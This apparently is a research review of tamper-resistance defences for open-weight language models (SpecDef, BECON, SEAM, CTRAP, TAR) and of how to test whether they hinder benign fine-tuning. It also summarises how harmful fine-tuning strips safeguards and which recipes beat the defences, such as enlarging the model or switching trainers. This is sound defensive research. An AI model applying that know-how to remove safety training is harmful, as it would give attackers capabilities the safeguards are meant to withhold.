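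Divergence means that the model's perplexity on samples of Wikipedia text doubled. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so doubling it adds about 0.69 to that average. The Wikipedia text was unrelated to the training data, so the damage was to the model's general command of language. The runs already included two common precautions, a learning rate that ramps up gradually and a cap on the size of the gradient.

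Switching to another training method did not help much either. With LoRA on gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 10,000 made runs at all three learning rates diverge by step 10, whereas the undefended model trained normally. Rosati and colleagues also tried Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian, three optimizers that use information about the shape of the loss. Muon worked best, but it also diverged once the multiplier reached 100,000.

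Moderate inflation can instead speed training up. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. In the two-number model, Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ needs about 30,000 steps to raise the output from 2 to 3 without inflation. After inflation by 1,000, each step moves the output by 0.02, so 50 steps are enough. After inflation by a million, the first step overshoots to 22.

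Rosati and colleagues saw this with real models. With Muon at its lowest learning rate, the unaltered model trained for 765 steps without reaching the target, while the version with a multiplier of 1,000 stopped after an average of 335 steps with a higher score. The three runs differed in step count by more than that average, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. A defended model that learns faster than its baseline may be lightly inflated, and a slightly higher learning rate could make it diverge.

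All of this evidence comes from training on material the defence is supposed to block, and none of the paper's main experiments fine-tunes a SpecDef model on a permitted task. The closest test used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after an edit had removed Van Gogh's style. The researchers tried to teach the style again with LoRA, much as an illustrator might train a generator on her own drawings. With a multiplier of 10,000 on 25 or more of the model's 48 cross-attention matrices, the trained model produced only black images.

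There is little reason to expect fine-tuning on harmless text to go better, because the inflated matrices process every input. Rosati and colleagues list this lack of selectivity as a limitation. A benign fine-tuning test could still measure how much the damage varies between tasks and whether any learning rate works at the smaller multipliers.

SpecDef also causes problems for people who never train the model. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, immediately made SpecDef models numerically unstable. When Rosati and colleagues inflated every layer of the small model SmolLM2-360M, the inserted layers increased its size from 360 million to 876 million parameters.

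The paper recommends defences that slow convergence mainly for settings without adversaries, for instance to stop people from removing safeguards by accident. It proves that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore fast training by making the model larger. The defence therefore reliably slows only honest users with ordinary training recipes, many of whom will have harmless data.

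### Why high curvature is not enough

The two-weight example shows why Nguyen and colleagues flatten the harmful loss as well as raising its condition number. With a curvature of 10 along a and 0.01 along b, the condition number is 1,000. Yet if both weights start at 1 and η is 0.1, the first step takes a to zero and removes 99.9% of the loss. The weight b takes thousands of steps to approach zero, but it accounts for only the remaining 0.1%.

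What made that step so effective was a large gradient. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prove a bound from the other side, a minimum on how much loss must remain. Let Gₜ be the gap between the loss after t steps and its lowest possible value. If κ is above 2 and η lies between 1/(κσₘₐₓ) and 2/σₘₐₓ, then

Gₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ G₀ − c Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁻ⁱ⁾ ‖∇L(θᵢ)‖²

where c = (η − 1/(κσₘₐₓ))(1 − 1/κ²)

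and the sum runs over the steps taken so far. The first term is a share of the original gap, and a large κ makes that share shrink slowly. The second term subtracts an amount that depends on the squared size of the gradients met along the way. With κ = 1,000 and negligible gradients, at least 74% of the gap remains after 100 steps. With large gradients the right-hand side falls below zero, and the bound no longer rules out fast learning. (The published formula starts the sum at i = 1. It has to include the first gradient, i = 0, or the example above would contradict it.)

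A defender who wants harmful training to be slow thus needs both a high condition number and small harmful gradients around the released weights. Another inequality in the paper explains how the two fit together:

Gₜ ≤ ‖∇L(θₜ)‖² / (2σₘᵢₙ)

If the gradient has size 0.1 and the smallest curvature is 1, the loss is at most 0.005 above its minimum, so a small gradient means the model has already learned the task. If the smallest curvature is 0.001, the same gradient can occur on a plateau where the loss is as much as 5 above its minimum.

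To create such a plateau for harmful data, BECON's training algorithm takes a trial step of fixed length ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and penalises the drop in loss. For a short step the drop is about ρ‖∇L‖, where ∇L is the gradient of the harmful loss, so the penalty shrinks that gradient. The penalty gives most weight to the examples whose loss changes most.

To raise the condition number, BECON estimates curvature, because the full table of second derivatives is far too large to compute for a language model. It splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups, uses the squared size of each group's gradient as the estimate, and pushes the largest of these values up and the smallest down.

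The method's terms conflict somewhat, because one enlarges a gradient while the plateau term shrinks gradients, but the results suggest that the combination still works. In the GSM8K tests with partly harmful data described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B answered malicious requests harmfully. The rate was 23.9% after ordinary safety training. Adding only the curvature terms lowered it to 20.1%, adding only the plateau term lowered it to 10.4%, and adding both lowered it to 3.7%. None of these additions lowered accuracy on the maths problems.

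The theorem covers simpler training than that experiment, assuming positive curvature in every direction and plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. Nguyen and colleagues leave training on random batches to future work. Small gradients should also matter less under Adam. If a plateau makes every gradient a hundred times smaller, plain gradient descent takes steps a hundred times shorter, while Adam's steps stay about the same length.

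### Confining the slowdown to forbidden data

Someone who fine-tunes a defended model on permitted data needs to know whether the new shape of the loss applies to their task. Each dataset gives a different loss function, so a defence could in principle make the loss badly conditioned on harmful data while keeping it well conditioned on benign data. Zheng and colleagues worked out when this is possible in a simple case.

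In their setting, a developer releases a linear feature extractor, a matrix θ that turns inputs into features. The user freezes it and trains only a linear classifier on top, a method known as linear probing. With a squared-error loss, the table of second derivatives is θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX summarises how the inputs in the user's dataset X vary. The developer can influence this table only through θ. Zheng and colleagues count a model as immunized if θ makes the condition number much larger for the harmful dataset and no larger for the other dataset, and if the model still performs well on the original task.

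In an example with two features, the first varies more in the benign dataset, so K has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The second varies more in the harmful dataset, so the entries there are 1 and 4. Both condition numbers are 4. If the developer's matrix doubles the second feature, its entry in K grows fourfold. The benign entries become 4 and 4, which lowers the condition number to 1 and speeds up benign training. The harmful entries become 1 and 16, which raises the condition number to 16 and slows down harmful training.

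If the developer multiplies the second feature by 20 instead, the harmful condition number rises to 1,600, but the benign one rises to 100. For any multiplier of two or more, the harmful condition number is 16 times the benign one. In this example, the difference between the two datasets limits how selective the defence can be, and raising the multiplier above two slows benign training by the same proportion as harmful training.

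Zheng and colleagues note that when the main directions of variation in the two datasets line up perfectly, no θ can worsen conditioning for one and improve it for the other. This probably explains part of the risk for permitted tasks close to the forbidden domain. Ordinary and dangerous microbiology share most of their vocabulary and concepts, so it is hard to design a defence that targets one without affecting the other.

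Zheng and colleagues' training method adds two terms to the usual loss. One widens the gap between the smallest singular value of the harmful curvature matrix and the average, and the other narrows the gap between the largest singular value of the benign matrix and the average. They prove that, with suitable steps, the first term raises the harmful condition number and the second lowers the benign one. They tested the method on linear models and on two kinds of image network, ResNet and ViT. Language models are a harder case because fine-tuning them usually changes weights throughout the network, so the features change along with the classifier.

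BECON has been applied to language models, but its training objective has no equivalent of the term that protects benign conditioning. It contains only the harmful plateau and curvature terms and a loss for refusing harmful requests. Benign tasks are therefore protected only to the extent that their gradients and curvature differ from those of the harmful examples. Nguyen and colleagues' tests suggest that they often differ enough, apart from the small drop on GSM8K reported earlier.

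SEAM takes another route to selectivity by setting the harmful and harmless gradients against each other. For a small step, the change in one loss after training on the other is

ΔL(benign) ≈ −η ∇L(benign) · ∇L(harmful)

When the harmful and benign gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so a step that lowers either loss raises the other. Ordinary users should therefore have no trouble, and may even make the model safer. Problems would arise with a permitted dataset whose gradient resembles the harmful one. For example, a moderation company that trains on threats and insults might push the model towards the collapse meant for attackers.

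*Gradient Immunity* (2026) narrows the target further by tying the defence to particular examples. The method inserts a layer built from 100 harmful examples after the last transformer layer of Qwen3-14B or Llama-3.1-8B. It uses a null space, the set of inputs that a matrix maps to zero, which makes it possible to treat some directions differently from the rest. In the strictest tests with two of its three datasets, the harmful fine-tuning data are the same 100 examples used to build the layer. A defence can be very selective when it already has the attacker's data, and these tests don't show how it would treat harmful or harmless examples near the boundary.

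Rosati and colleagues propose developing SpecDef in a similar way. Inflating a singular value has the most effect on inputs that point along the corresponding direction. If forbidden inputs lay mainly along a few directions that permitted inputs seldom use, the defender could inflate only those. The title of the group's later paper, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (2026), describes this aim. A guarantee that harmful training is slow would not establish how well permitted tasks train unless it also limited how much the benign curvature can rise, and that limit needs its own proof or test.

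### Missing knowledge and learning speed

Data filtering seems to avoid these problems. It relies on missing knowledge to slow harmful training, so the loss on other subjects should have an ordinary shape. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that missing information and slow learning are distinct.

They give an example with a single weight. The model predicts a·x, where x is either +1 or −1 and the correct answer equals x. At release a is 0, so the output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer, although the input does. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, which solves the task perfectly.

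The most important experiment for benign testing uses the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. The unfiltered model initially needed a median of 125 updates to reach 60% training accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, and the filtered model needed 150. The researchers then rewrote some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs, much as SpecDef does. It now needed 225 updates, more than the filtered model, although it had lost no information. Rewriting lowered its post-training accuracy on new questions from 60.0% to 42.7%. Rewriting could also remove the filtered model's disadvantage in training accuracy.

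Each result comes from three runs with plain gradient descent on random batches, and an optimizer like Adam would respond to the rewriting differently. Even so, two models can learn at different speeds because their weights represent the same function differently, and a tester who compares separately trained models could mistake this for an effect of the defence. A baseline that shares its weights with the defended model up to the tamper-resistance step removes most of that doubt. Filtered models have no such baseline, so they should be tested with several learning rates and, ideally, more than one training run of each model.

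The order of earlier training can matter too. The same researchers trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a long stream of text containing a fixed amount of news classification or restaurant descriptions, and varied where that material appeared. The later it appeared, the faster the model tended to relearn the task. A defence that adds a long final stage of training on refusals or harmful examples might therefore slow benign learning slightly, just because more training comes between the useful material and the fine-tuning. A tester could control for this by giving the baseline an equally long final stage of neutral training.

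## Choosing learning rates and training budgets

Fine-tuning a defended model and its baseline once each, at the same learning rate, shows only how the two compare at that rate. At another rate the gap can be several times larger, or one of the models may not learn at all. A fair test therefore requires training both models at a range of rates.

### How much the rate matters

The best evidence comes from the SpecDef paper, in which Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and models with ten earlier defences on hazardous-biology questions. Each run ended when the model reached the 60% target described earlier on a multiple-choice proxy for dangerous knowledge, or after 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs for some of the models. ELM, RMU and GradDiff are unlearning methods.

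| Model | Starting score | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 23% | over 510 | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance (filtered) | 41% | – | – | – | over 510 | 126 |
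| TAR steps ÷ undefended steps | | over 5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, seven of the nine defended models tested did not reach the target within the 510-step budget. TAR improved only from 29.0% to 30.7%. At 8 × 10⁻⁶, all nine reached the target, in 90 steps or fewer on average. Testing only the lowest rate would have made most of these models seem untrainable, although most were only slightly slow at 8 × 10⁻⁶.

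The ratios for TAR are rough because performance was checked only every ten steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the undefended model passed the target between steps 11 and 20, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 6. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it had passed the target by the first check and may have needed far fewer than ten steps.

TAR also had 31 points to gain, compared with only 12 for the undefended model. That can't be the whole explanation, since ELM started lower than TAR and still needed only 23 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. But ELM and TAR suppress knowledge in different ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tamper resistance either.

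The larger caveat is that TAR is designed to block learning of this subject, so slow learning here means the defence works. On a permitted task, the ratio might be close to 1. Still, the experiment shows that a measured slowdown can depend strongly on the learning rate, which is reason to expect the same problem in benign tests.

### The default recipe and the tuned recipe

The developer with the Finnish customer complaints has a training recipe that worked on the undefended model. If she uses it unchanged on the defended model, training may fail, though she may be able to fix this by searching for a better learning rate. A test should report results both with the original recipe and after a search, because only some users will search.

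Let η₀ be the rate the user already uses, and let t(s; η) be the steps a model needs to reach the target score s at rate η. Then:

Default ratio = t_D(s; η₀) / t_B(s; η₀)

Tuned ratio = min over η of t_D(s; η) / min over η of t_B(s; η)

TAR fails the default test in the table, which uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁵, it reaches the target in 66 steps. The undefended model needs 93 steps at 10⁻⁶ but only 10 at its best rate, so TAR takes 6.6 times as many steps when both rates are tuned. Comparing TAR's 66 steps with the undefended model's 93 would wrongly suggest that the defence speeds up learning, because only TAR's rate has been raised.

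Both models therefore need to be tuned with the same number of learning rates, the same number of runs and the same rule for choosing among them. An automated search, such as the 40-trial sweeps that Hossain and colleagues ran in TamperBench, also works if both models get the same number of trials.

When the tester has no particular user in mind, the baseline's best rate is a sensible η₀, since a careful user of the undefended model would have chosen a similar rate. Reporting how many of the tested rates work is also useful. If the baseline trains at five rates out of seven and the defended model at two, a user who guesses a rate will fail much more often with the defended model.

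### Finding both ends of the usable range

A learning rate is usable if it is high enough for the model to learn and low enough that training doesn't ruin it. High curvature lowers the highest stable rate, so a defence is likely to change the upper limit, and a sweep that stops below that limit would miss the change. In the table, the undefended model trained at every rate, so its usable range spans at least a factor of 30, while TAR's spans at least a factor of 6. Neither model diverged, so the table doesn't show the upper limit for either.

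*PACZero* (2026), which proposes a privacy-preserving way to fine-tune, reports a more complete sweep on an undefended model and a permitted task. The sweep covers OPT-1.3B, a small open model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Accuracy was 34% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 52% at 5 × 10⁻⁵, 59% at 10⁻⁴ and zero at 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the best rate was only one grid step below total failure. If a defence had lowered the highest workable learning rate by a factor of five or more, fine-tuning at 10⁻⁴ would have produced a useless model, although a lower rate might still have worked well.

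The lowest usable learning rate depends on the model as well as the defence. Rosati and colleagues note that the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which has no defence, starts to learn only at about 10⁻⁵. This is presumably why the table has no results for the filtered version at lower rates. If the filtered model made no progress at 10⁻⁶, filtering would not be the cause, because the unfiltered model wouldn't learn at that rate either. The filtered model's failure at 10⁻⁵ is also hard to interpret, because the unfiltered model only begins to learn at about that rate.

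A floor like this can come from rounding. If the trainer stores weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. An Adam step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ then rounds back to the old value, and the weight never changes. The baseline and the defended model should therefore use the same number format.

The range of workable learning rates also shifts with the optimizer. In the SpecDef paper's runs on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B without SpecDef, the model reached the target with AdamW at 10⁻⁵ in 26 steps on average. With Muon it fell short at that rate and needed 5 × 10⁻⁵, reaching the target in 316 steps. With Sophia, at least one of the three runs diverged at 2 × 10⁻⁵, although AdamW still trained the model at 3 × 10⁻⁵. For LoRA on gpt-oss-20b, the workable rates were between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. A tester who changes the optimizer, or switches between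 LoRA and full fine-tuning, has to sweep learning rates again.

### Step budgets

With Adam, a model trained at a tenth of the learning rate may need up to ten times as many steps. A fixed step limit therefore puts low rates at a disadvantage, especially for models that learn slowly. For TAR, the learning rate times the number of steps to the target was about 0.0006 at each of the three middle rates. If that held at 10⁻⁶, TAR would have needed 600 steps or a little more, just over the limit of 510. It may therefore have failed to reach the target at that rate partly because of the limit.

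But this kind of extrapolation is unreliable. In another experiment in the SpecDef paper, TAR trained on harmful question answering was still just short of the target after 2,597 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but reached it in 103 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B needed 293 steps at the lower rate and 96 at the higher one. On the same task, TAR therefore needed at least 8.8 times as many steps as the ordinary model at the lower rate, but only about 7% more at the higher one.

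The training budget should be large enough to measure the largest slowdown the tester cares about. If the baseline reaches the target in 250 steps and the limit is 500, any slowdown of more than 2x is recorded only as "not reached". Many recipes gradually reduce the learning rate towards zero by the last step, so a score at step 500 depends on whether the run was due to end at step 500 or step 2,000. A brief warmup followed by a constant rate avoids this and lets the tester read the results for several budgets from one run.

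### Seeds, data order and training code

Two runs with identical settings can give different results because the random seed determines the order of the training examples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in two defences, RepNoise and TAR, using the released models and the original code, data and settings. Their only change for RepNoise was to shuffle the training data, which the original code did not do. The published RepNoise results fell within the range of five runs with different seeds, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left RepNoise about as harmful as the undefended model. TAR's results also varied widely between seeds.

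When Qi and colleagues replaced the original custom trainers with a widely used standard one and kept the settings the same, fine-tuning became more stable and overcame the defences more consistently. One difference between the trainers was which tokens counted towards the loss. With TAR, the loss spiked in the first few steps under some schedules, and a gentler start largely removed the spike.

These experiments all measured harmful fine-tuning, but shuffling and schedules affect harmless training in the same way. A developer who trains a TAR model on her own permitted data could see the same early spike and conclude that the model is broken. Warm-up length is therefore worth specifying as part of the training setup and, if the budget allows, tuning as a second hyperparameter.

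Some defended models vary much more than others. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix to the RepNoise paper that the method is very sensitive to the seed. Nguyen and colleagues reran RepNoise and BECON with three seeds at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and measured how often the models answered malicious prompts harmfully:

| Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
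| RepNoise | 9.6% | 46.2% | 42.2% |
| BECON | 34.3% | 33.1% | 32.9% |

RepNoise looks far more resistant on the first seed but less resistant on the other two. If benign fine-tuning on such a model varied as much, the same recipe would give some users good results and others bad ones, and they could not tell why.

The baseline needs just as many seeds, because undefended models vary too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned for four epochs on an ordinary instruction dataset could have a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Small test sets add more noise. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained one configuration of a defence twice, and the model refused 20% of harmful requests after the first run and 40% after the second, a difference of only two responses on a ten-prompt test.

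Averages can hide large differences between runs. Qi and colleagues criticise the TAR paper for reporting a single mean over 28 fine-tuning attacks, since a defence that fails badly against a few of them can still have a good mean. Average step counts have a similar problem. GradDiff's average of 223 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ has a spread of ±248, which is consistent with two runs of about 80 steps and one that hit the limit of 510. In that case, no run took close to 223 steps. For a benign test, listing every run, or giving the median and the number of failed runs, is more informative.

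### What benign tests have used so far

No paper published in 2025 or 2026 appears to sweep learning rates on permitted tasks for a defended model. Existing sweeps measure resistance to tampering. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned BECON on harmful data at six rates spanning a 200-fold range, but used a single rate, 10⁻⁵, and one seed for SST2, AG News and GSM8K. *Antibody* (2026), which presents another defence, varies the learning rate and the number of epochs but plots only the harmful score.

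BECON's benign learning rate may also have been too low for either model. Nguyen and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 32 and a scaling setting of 4, which multiplies the LoRA update by 4/32, or one eighth. The SpecDef paper's LoRA runs on gpt-oss-20b multiplied it by 2 and used learning rates of at least 10⁻⁴. Counting both the learning rate and the scaling, BECON's benign runs took steps about 160 times smaller than the smallest steps in those runs. The models and tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that BECON's rate was too low. Still, the low GSM8K scores reported earlier may partly reflect undertraining, and a better learning rate could shrink or widen the two-point gap between the undefended model and BECON.

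Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, present a defence that pushes selected units into a state where they pass on very little gradient. They tested benign learning by fine-tuning on economics for two epochs with one seed, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ that they say they did not calibrate. For Qwen3.5-2B, one of their three models, economics accuracy fell during training both with and without the defence, from 65.2% to 64.4% in the undefended model. A training recipe that doesn't improve the undefended model can't show whether a defence impedes learning. A short sweep of learning rates on that model would have revealed the problem beforehand.

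Tamirisa and colleagues ran their own benign fine-tuning test of TAR at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, close to the rate at which TAR made almost no progress in the relearning table. Such a low rate is a risky choice for showing that a defended model can still learn.

### A sample plan

If one epoch takes 500 steps and the tester uses full fine-tuning with AdamW, a reasonable grid has seven learning rates, each about three times the one before: 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. For LoRA, the grid should start higher, at around 10⁻⁵.

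In the first stage, the tester trains each model once at every learning rate, using the same seed. If a model's best rate is at the end of the grid, or if even the highest rate does not ruin the model, the tester adds up to two more rates for it. The best rate for each model is the one that scores highest on validation data, which is kept separate from the final test set.

The second stage uses five new seeds and three combinations of model and learning rate: the baseline at its best rate, the defended model at that same rate, and the defended model at its own best rate. The first two give the default comparison, and the first and third give the tuned one. New seeds matter because the best rate in a one-seed sweep may have come out ahead by chance. Both models should use the same five seeds so that they see the examples in the same order.

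| Stage | Combinations | Seeds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 2 models × 7 rates | 1 | 14 |
| Extra rates, if needed | up to 2 per model | 1 | 0 to 4 |
| Confirmation | 3, or 2 if both models have the same best rate | 5 | 10 to 15 |
| Total | | | 24 to 33 |

Every run has a limit of 2,000 steps, or four epochs, with a short warm-up and then a constant learning rate. If the baseline reaches the target at about step 250, this limit is enough to measure a slowdown of up to eightfold. Scoring the model every 25 steps keeps the rounding error to about a tenth of the baseline's time to target.

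A run should end early only if perplexity on unrelated text is at least double its starting value at two checks in a row, since a single high reading could be a brief spike that the model recovers from. The tester shouldn't stop a run just because the score is flat, since a defended model may start slowly and then learn quickly. For each run, the tester should report the checkpoint with the best validation score, along with the score after one epoch for users who can't train for longer.

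This takes at most 66,000 steps per task, as many as 132 ordinary one-epoch fine-tuning runs. Adding a second task closer to the forbidden domain would double the total. Runs that diverge take far fewer steps because they end early. Using three seeds instead of five in the second stage would save up to six runs but make occasional failures easier to miss. If a defended model fails in one run out of five on average, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 67% with five seeds and 49% with three.

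## Reading the training run for slow learning, divergence and collapse

Two fine-tuning runs can end with the same score even though one model may only need more training and the other is losing abilities that the task score doesn't cover. A tester needs a record of the whole run to tell them apart. This matters most for defences meant to ruin the model when someone trains it on harmful data, because harmless data might set off the same reaction.

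### What to record

| Quantity | How often | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Every step | Whether the model is fitting its examples |
| Gradient norm, before any clipping | Every step | Instability, often before the score changes |
| Loss on task examples kept out of training | Every 25 steps | Whether the model is learning or memorising |
| Task score | Every 25 steps | Whether the model is getting better at the job |
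| Perplexity on unrelated text | Every 25 steps | Damage to general language ability |
| Answers to about 20 fixed prompts | Every 100 steps | Repetition, wrong formats and nonsense |

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, a single number for how steep the loss is at the current weights.

A few extra checks in the first 25 steps add little work and catch early problems. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) spaced 21 checkpoints roughly logarithmically between step 1 and step 3,375, and trained an undefended model with the same recipe for comparison. They were testing resistance to harmful fine-tuning, but the design suits benign tests too. They warn that their early checkpoints fall inside the warm-up. A defended model can look stable then because it has barely started training.

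At least half of the fixed prompts should be unrelated to the task, because a model trained to label film reviews with one word may still choose the right label after it has lost the ability to write a paragraph. Repetition is easy to measure automatically. *No Model Required* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's collapse over six generations of fine-tuning showed up as repeated phrases and less varied word sequences, which a statistic computed from the text alone could detect. A cruder check is to compare the share of distinct words in each answer with the share in the same model's answers before training.

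The baseline needs the same record, because undefended models also lose abilities during fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues saw a large drop in MMLU-Pro score after applying CTRL, a defence that curates training data. They found a similar drop when they fine-tuned on the same benign data without curation, so the drop wasn't specific to the defence.

### Five patterns

| Pattern | Training loss | Perplexity on unrelated text | Task score |
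|---|---|---|---|
| Slow but steady learning | Falls smoothly, but gradually | Stable | Rises gradually |
| Plateau, then a drop | Flat, then falls quickly | Stable | Flat, then rises quickly |
| Early spike | Jumps in the first steps, then recovers | May jump, then recovers | May dip, then rises |
| Divergence | Rises and stays high | Rises sharply | Falls to chance or below |
| General collapse | Falls as usual | Rises | May keep rising for a while |

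Slow learning is the easiest problem to fix. If the defended model's curve looks like the baseline's stretched along the time axis, more steps or a higher learning rate should close most of the gap.

A model whose loss has plateaued looks unable to learn until the loss suddenly falls. The gradient norm helps identify the cause of the plateau. A very small norm suggests that the loss is flat around the released weights, which is what BECON is designed to achieve for harmful data. If the norm is similar to the baseline's but the loss doesn't move, the learning rate is probably too low or rounding is erasing the updates.

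Early spikes and divergence both begin with a sudden rise in the loss. TAR's loss spiked and recovered under some schedules, whereas SpecDef models diverged within ten steps and did not recover.

General collapse is the hardest to notice because the training loss can keep falling while the model forgets what isn't in its fine-tuning examples. The damage shows up only in perplexity, a general benchmark or answers to unrelated prompts.

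In the following invented example, three defended models finish ten points behind the baseline.

| Training steps | Baseline | Slow learner | Plateau | Late decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 250 | 70 | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| 500 | 78 | 56 | 42 | 75 |
| 750 | 80 | 63 | 62 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The slow learner and the plateau model are still improving and would probably benefit from another 500 steps. Training of the model in the last column should have stopped at step 750, and continuing might make it much worse. All three developers would draw the same conclusion from a report that gave only the final score of 70.

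### Defences that are meant to collapse

SEAM and CTRAP are designed so that training on harmful data destroys the model's general abilities. Wang and colleagues build SEAM by minimising a loss with three terms:

L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β L_trap

L_trap = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

Here g_h is the gradient on harmful examples and g_b is the gradient on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. L_trap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are exactly opposed, so minimising it pushes them apart. L_unlearn raises the model's loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because L_trap depends on gradients, minimising it exactly would require second derivatives of the whole model. Wang and colleagues estimate these by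 comparing gradients at the current weights with those at slightly shifted weights.

Suppose the harmful gradient has length 2, the harmless one has length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.5. A plain gradient step on harmful data at a learning rate of 0.01 then raises the loss on harmless text by about 0.01. If nothing else changed, 100 such steps would add 1 to that loss and multiply perplexity by 2.7.

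In Wang and colleagues' tests, undefended Llama-2-7B averaged 51.6% on four general benchmarks. After harmful training at the highest learning rates, the SEAM version scored about 26%, close to random guessing, and its answers were strings of commas and short words such as "to" and "the". A classifier rated those answers 0% harmful, so the broken model would have looked excellent on a safety score alone.

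The damage is also very hard to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed model on 10,000 harmless examples for 50 epochs, and its average rose only from 24.5% to 25.5%. A developer who triggers the collapse by accident will have to go back to an earlier checkpoint, so saving one at every evaluation is worthwhile.

CTRAP trains the model to be one harmful step away from collapse. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, define collapse as giving the same fixed word, "error", whatever the input:

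L_collapse(θ) = − average of log p("error" | text so far; θ)

They then minimise

L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − α ∇L_harmful(θ))

L_align rewards normal, safe behaviour at the released weights. For the second term, the algorithm computes the harmful gradient, takes a simulated step of size α along it, and measures how strongly the resulting model predicts "error" in ordinary dialogue. Training makes that prediction more likely. Both α and λ are 0.1 by default.

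*SDD* (2025) presents a third defence of this type, which trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later harmful training also damages its general abilities. The paper concludes that users with benign intentions won't be affected, a claim to test for each released model.

Collapse can also be partial. When Zloczower and colleagues trained a CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B on harmful data, its accuracy on 600 general questions fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, still well above chance. A tester who looks only for nonsense in the output could miss a drop of that size on harmless data.

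### Does harmless data set off the collapse?

Both papers fine-tuned defended and undefended models on three familiar tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the undefended model first.

| Defence and model | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, Llama-2-7B | 94.0 / 94.4 | 90.0 / 89.7 | 18.8 / 17.3 |
| CTRAP, Llama-2-7B | 92.7 / 92.3 | 85.9 / 85.9 | 10.9 / 10.8 |
| CTRAP, Qwen2-7B | 92.4 / 94.5 | 84.2 / 82.4 | 60.5 / 57.5 |
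| CTRAP, Gemma-2-9B | 94.0 / 94.2 | 86.6 / 86.5 | 50.7 / 53.8 |

None of these results suggests a collapse. CTRAP and the baseline both average 40.7% accuracy on GSM8K over the three models, but CTRAP's average combines a three-point loss on Qwen2 with a three-point gain on Gemma-2. With 1,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so both differences may be noise. The classification tasks are a weak test for collapse because their answers are single labels.

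Yi and colleagues used LoRA with 500 examples, 20 epochs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same learning rate that may have undertrained the models in BECON's tests. The low rate matters less here, because the same settings with harmful data did produce the "error" answers. The benign runs therefore moved the weights far enough that a trap would have appeared.

They also plotted the collapse loss during fine-tuning. It stayed flat on harmless data and, according to the paper, rose on harmful data. By their formula, it should fall as the model collapses, because a collapsed model predicts "error" with high probability, so the curves probably show some other quantity, such as the ordinary loss on general text. The contrast between harmful and harmless data is still encouraging, but a tester repeating the experiment should measure perplexity instead.

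SEAM has had more varied benign tests, all apparently on Llama-2-7B:

- After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its general benchmark average was 51.5%, compared with 50.9% before. Harmful training with the same settings lowered it to 42.7%.
- With harmful examples making up a fifth of the data, the average was still 50.8%. A few bad examples in an honest dataset therefore seem unlikely to trigger the collapse.
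- After fine-tuning on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, the average rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and the model wrongly refused 8% of safe prompts, down from 16%.
- After fine-tuning on exam questions, it scored 43.3% in maths and logic, 51.8% in medicine and 53.5% in law and politics. The undefended model scored 44.7%, 51.2% and 52.8%.

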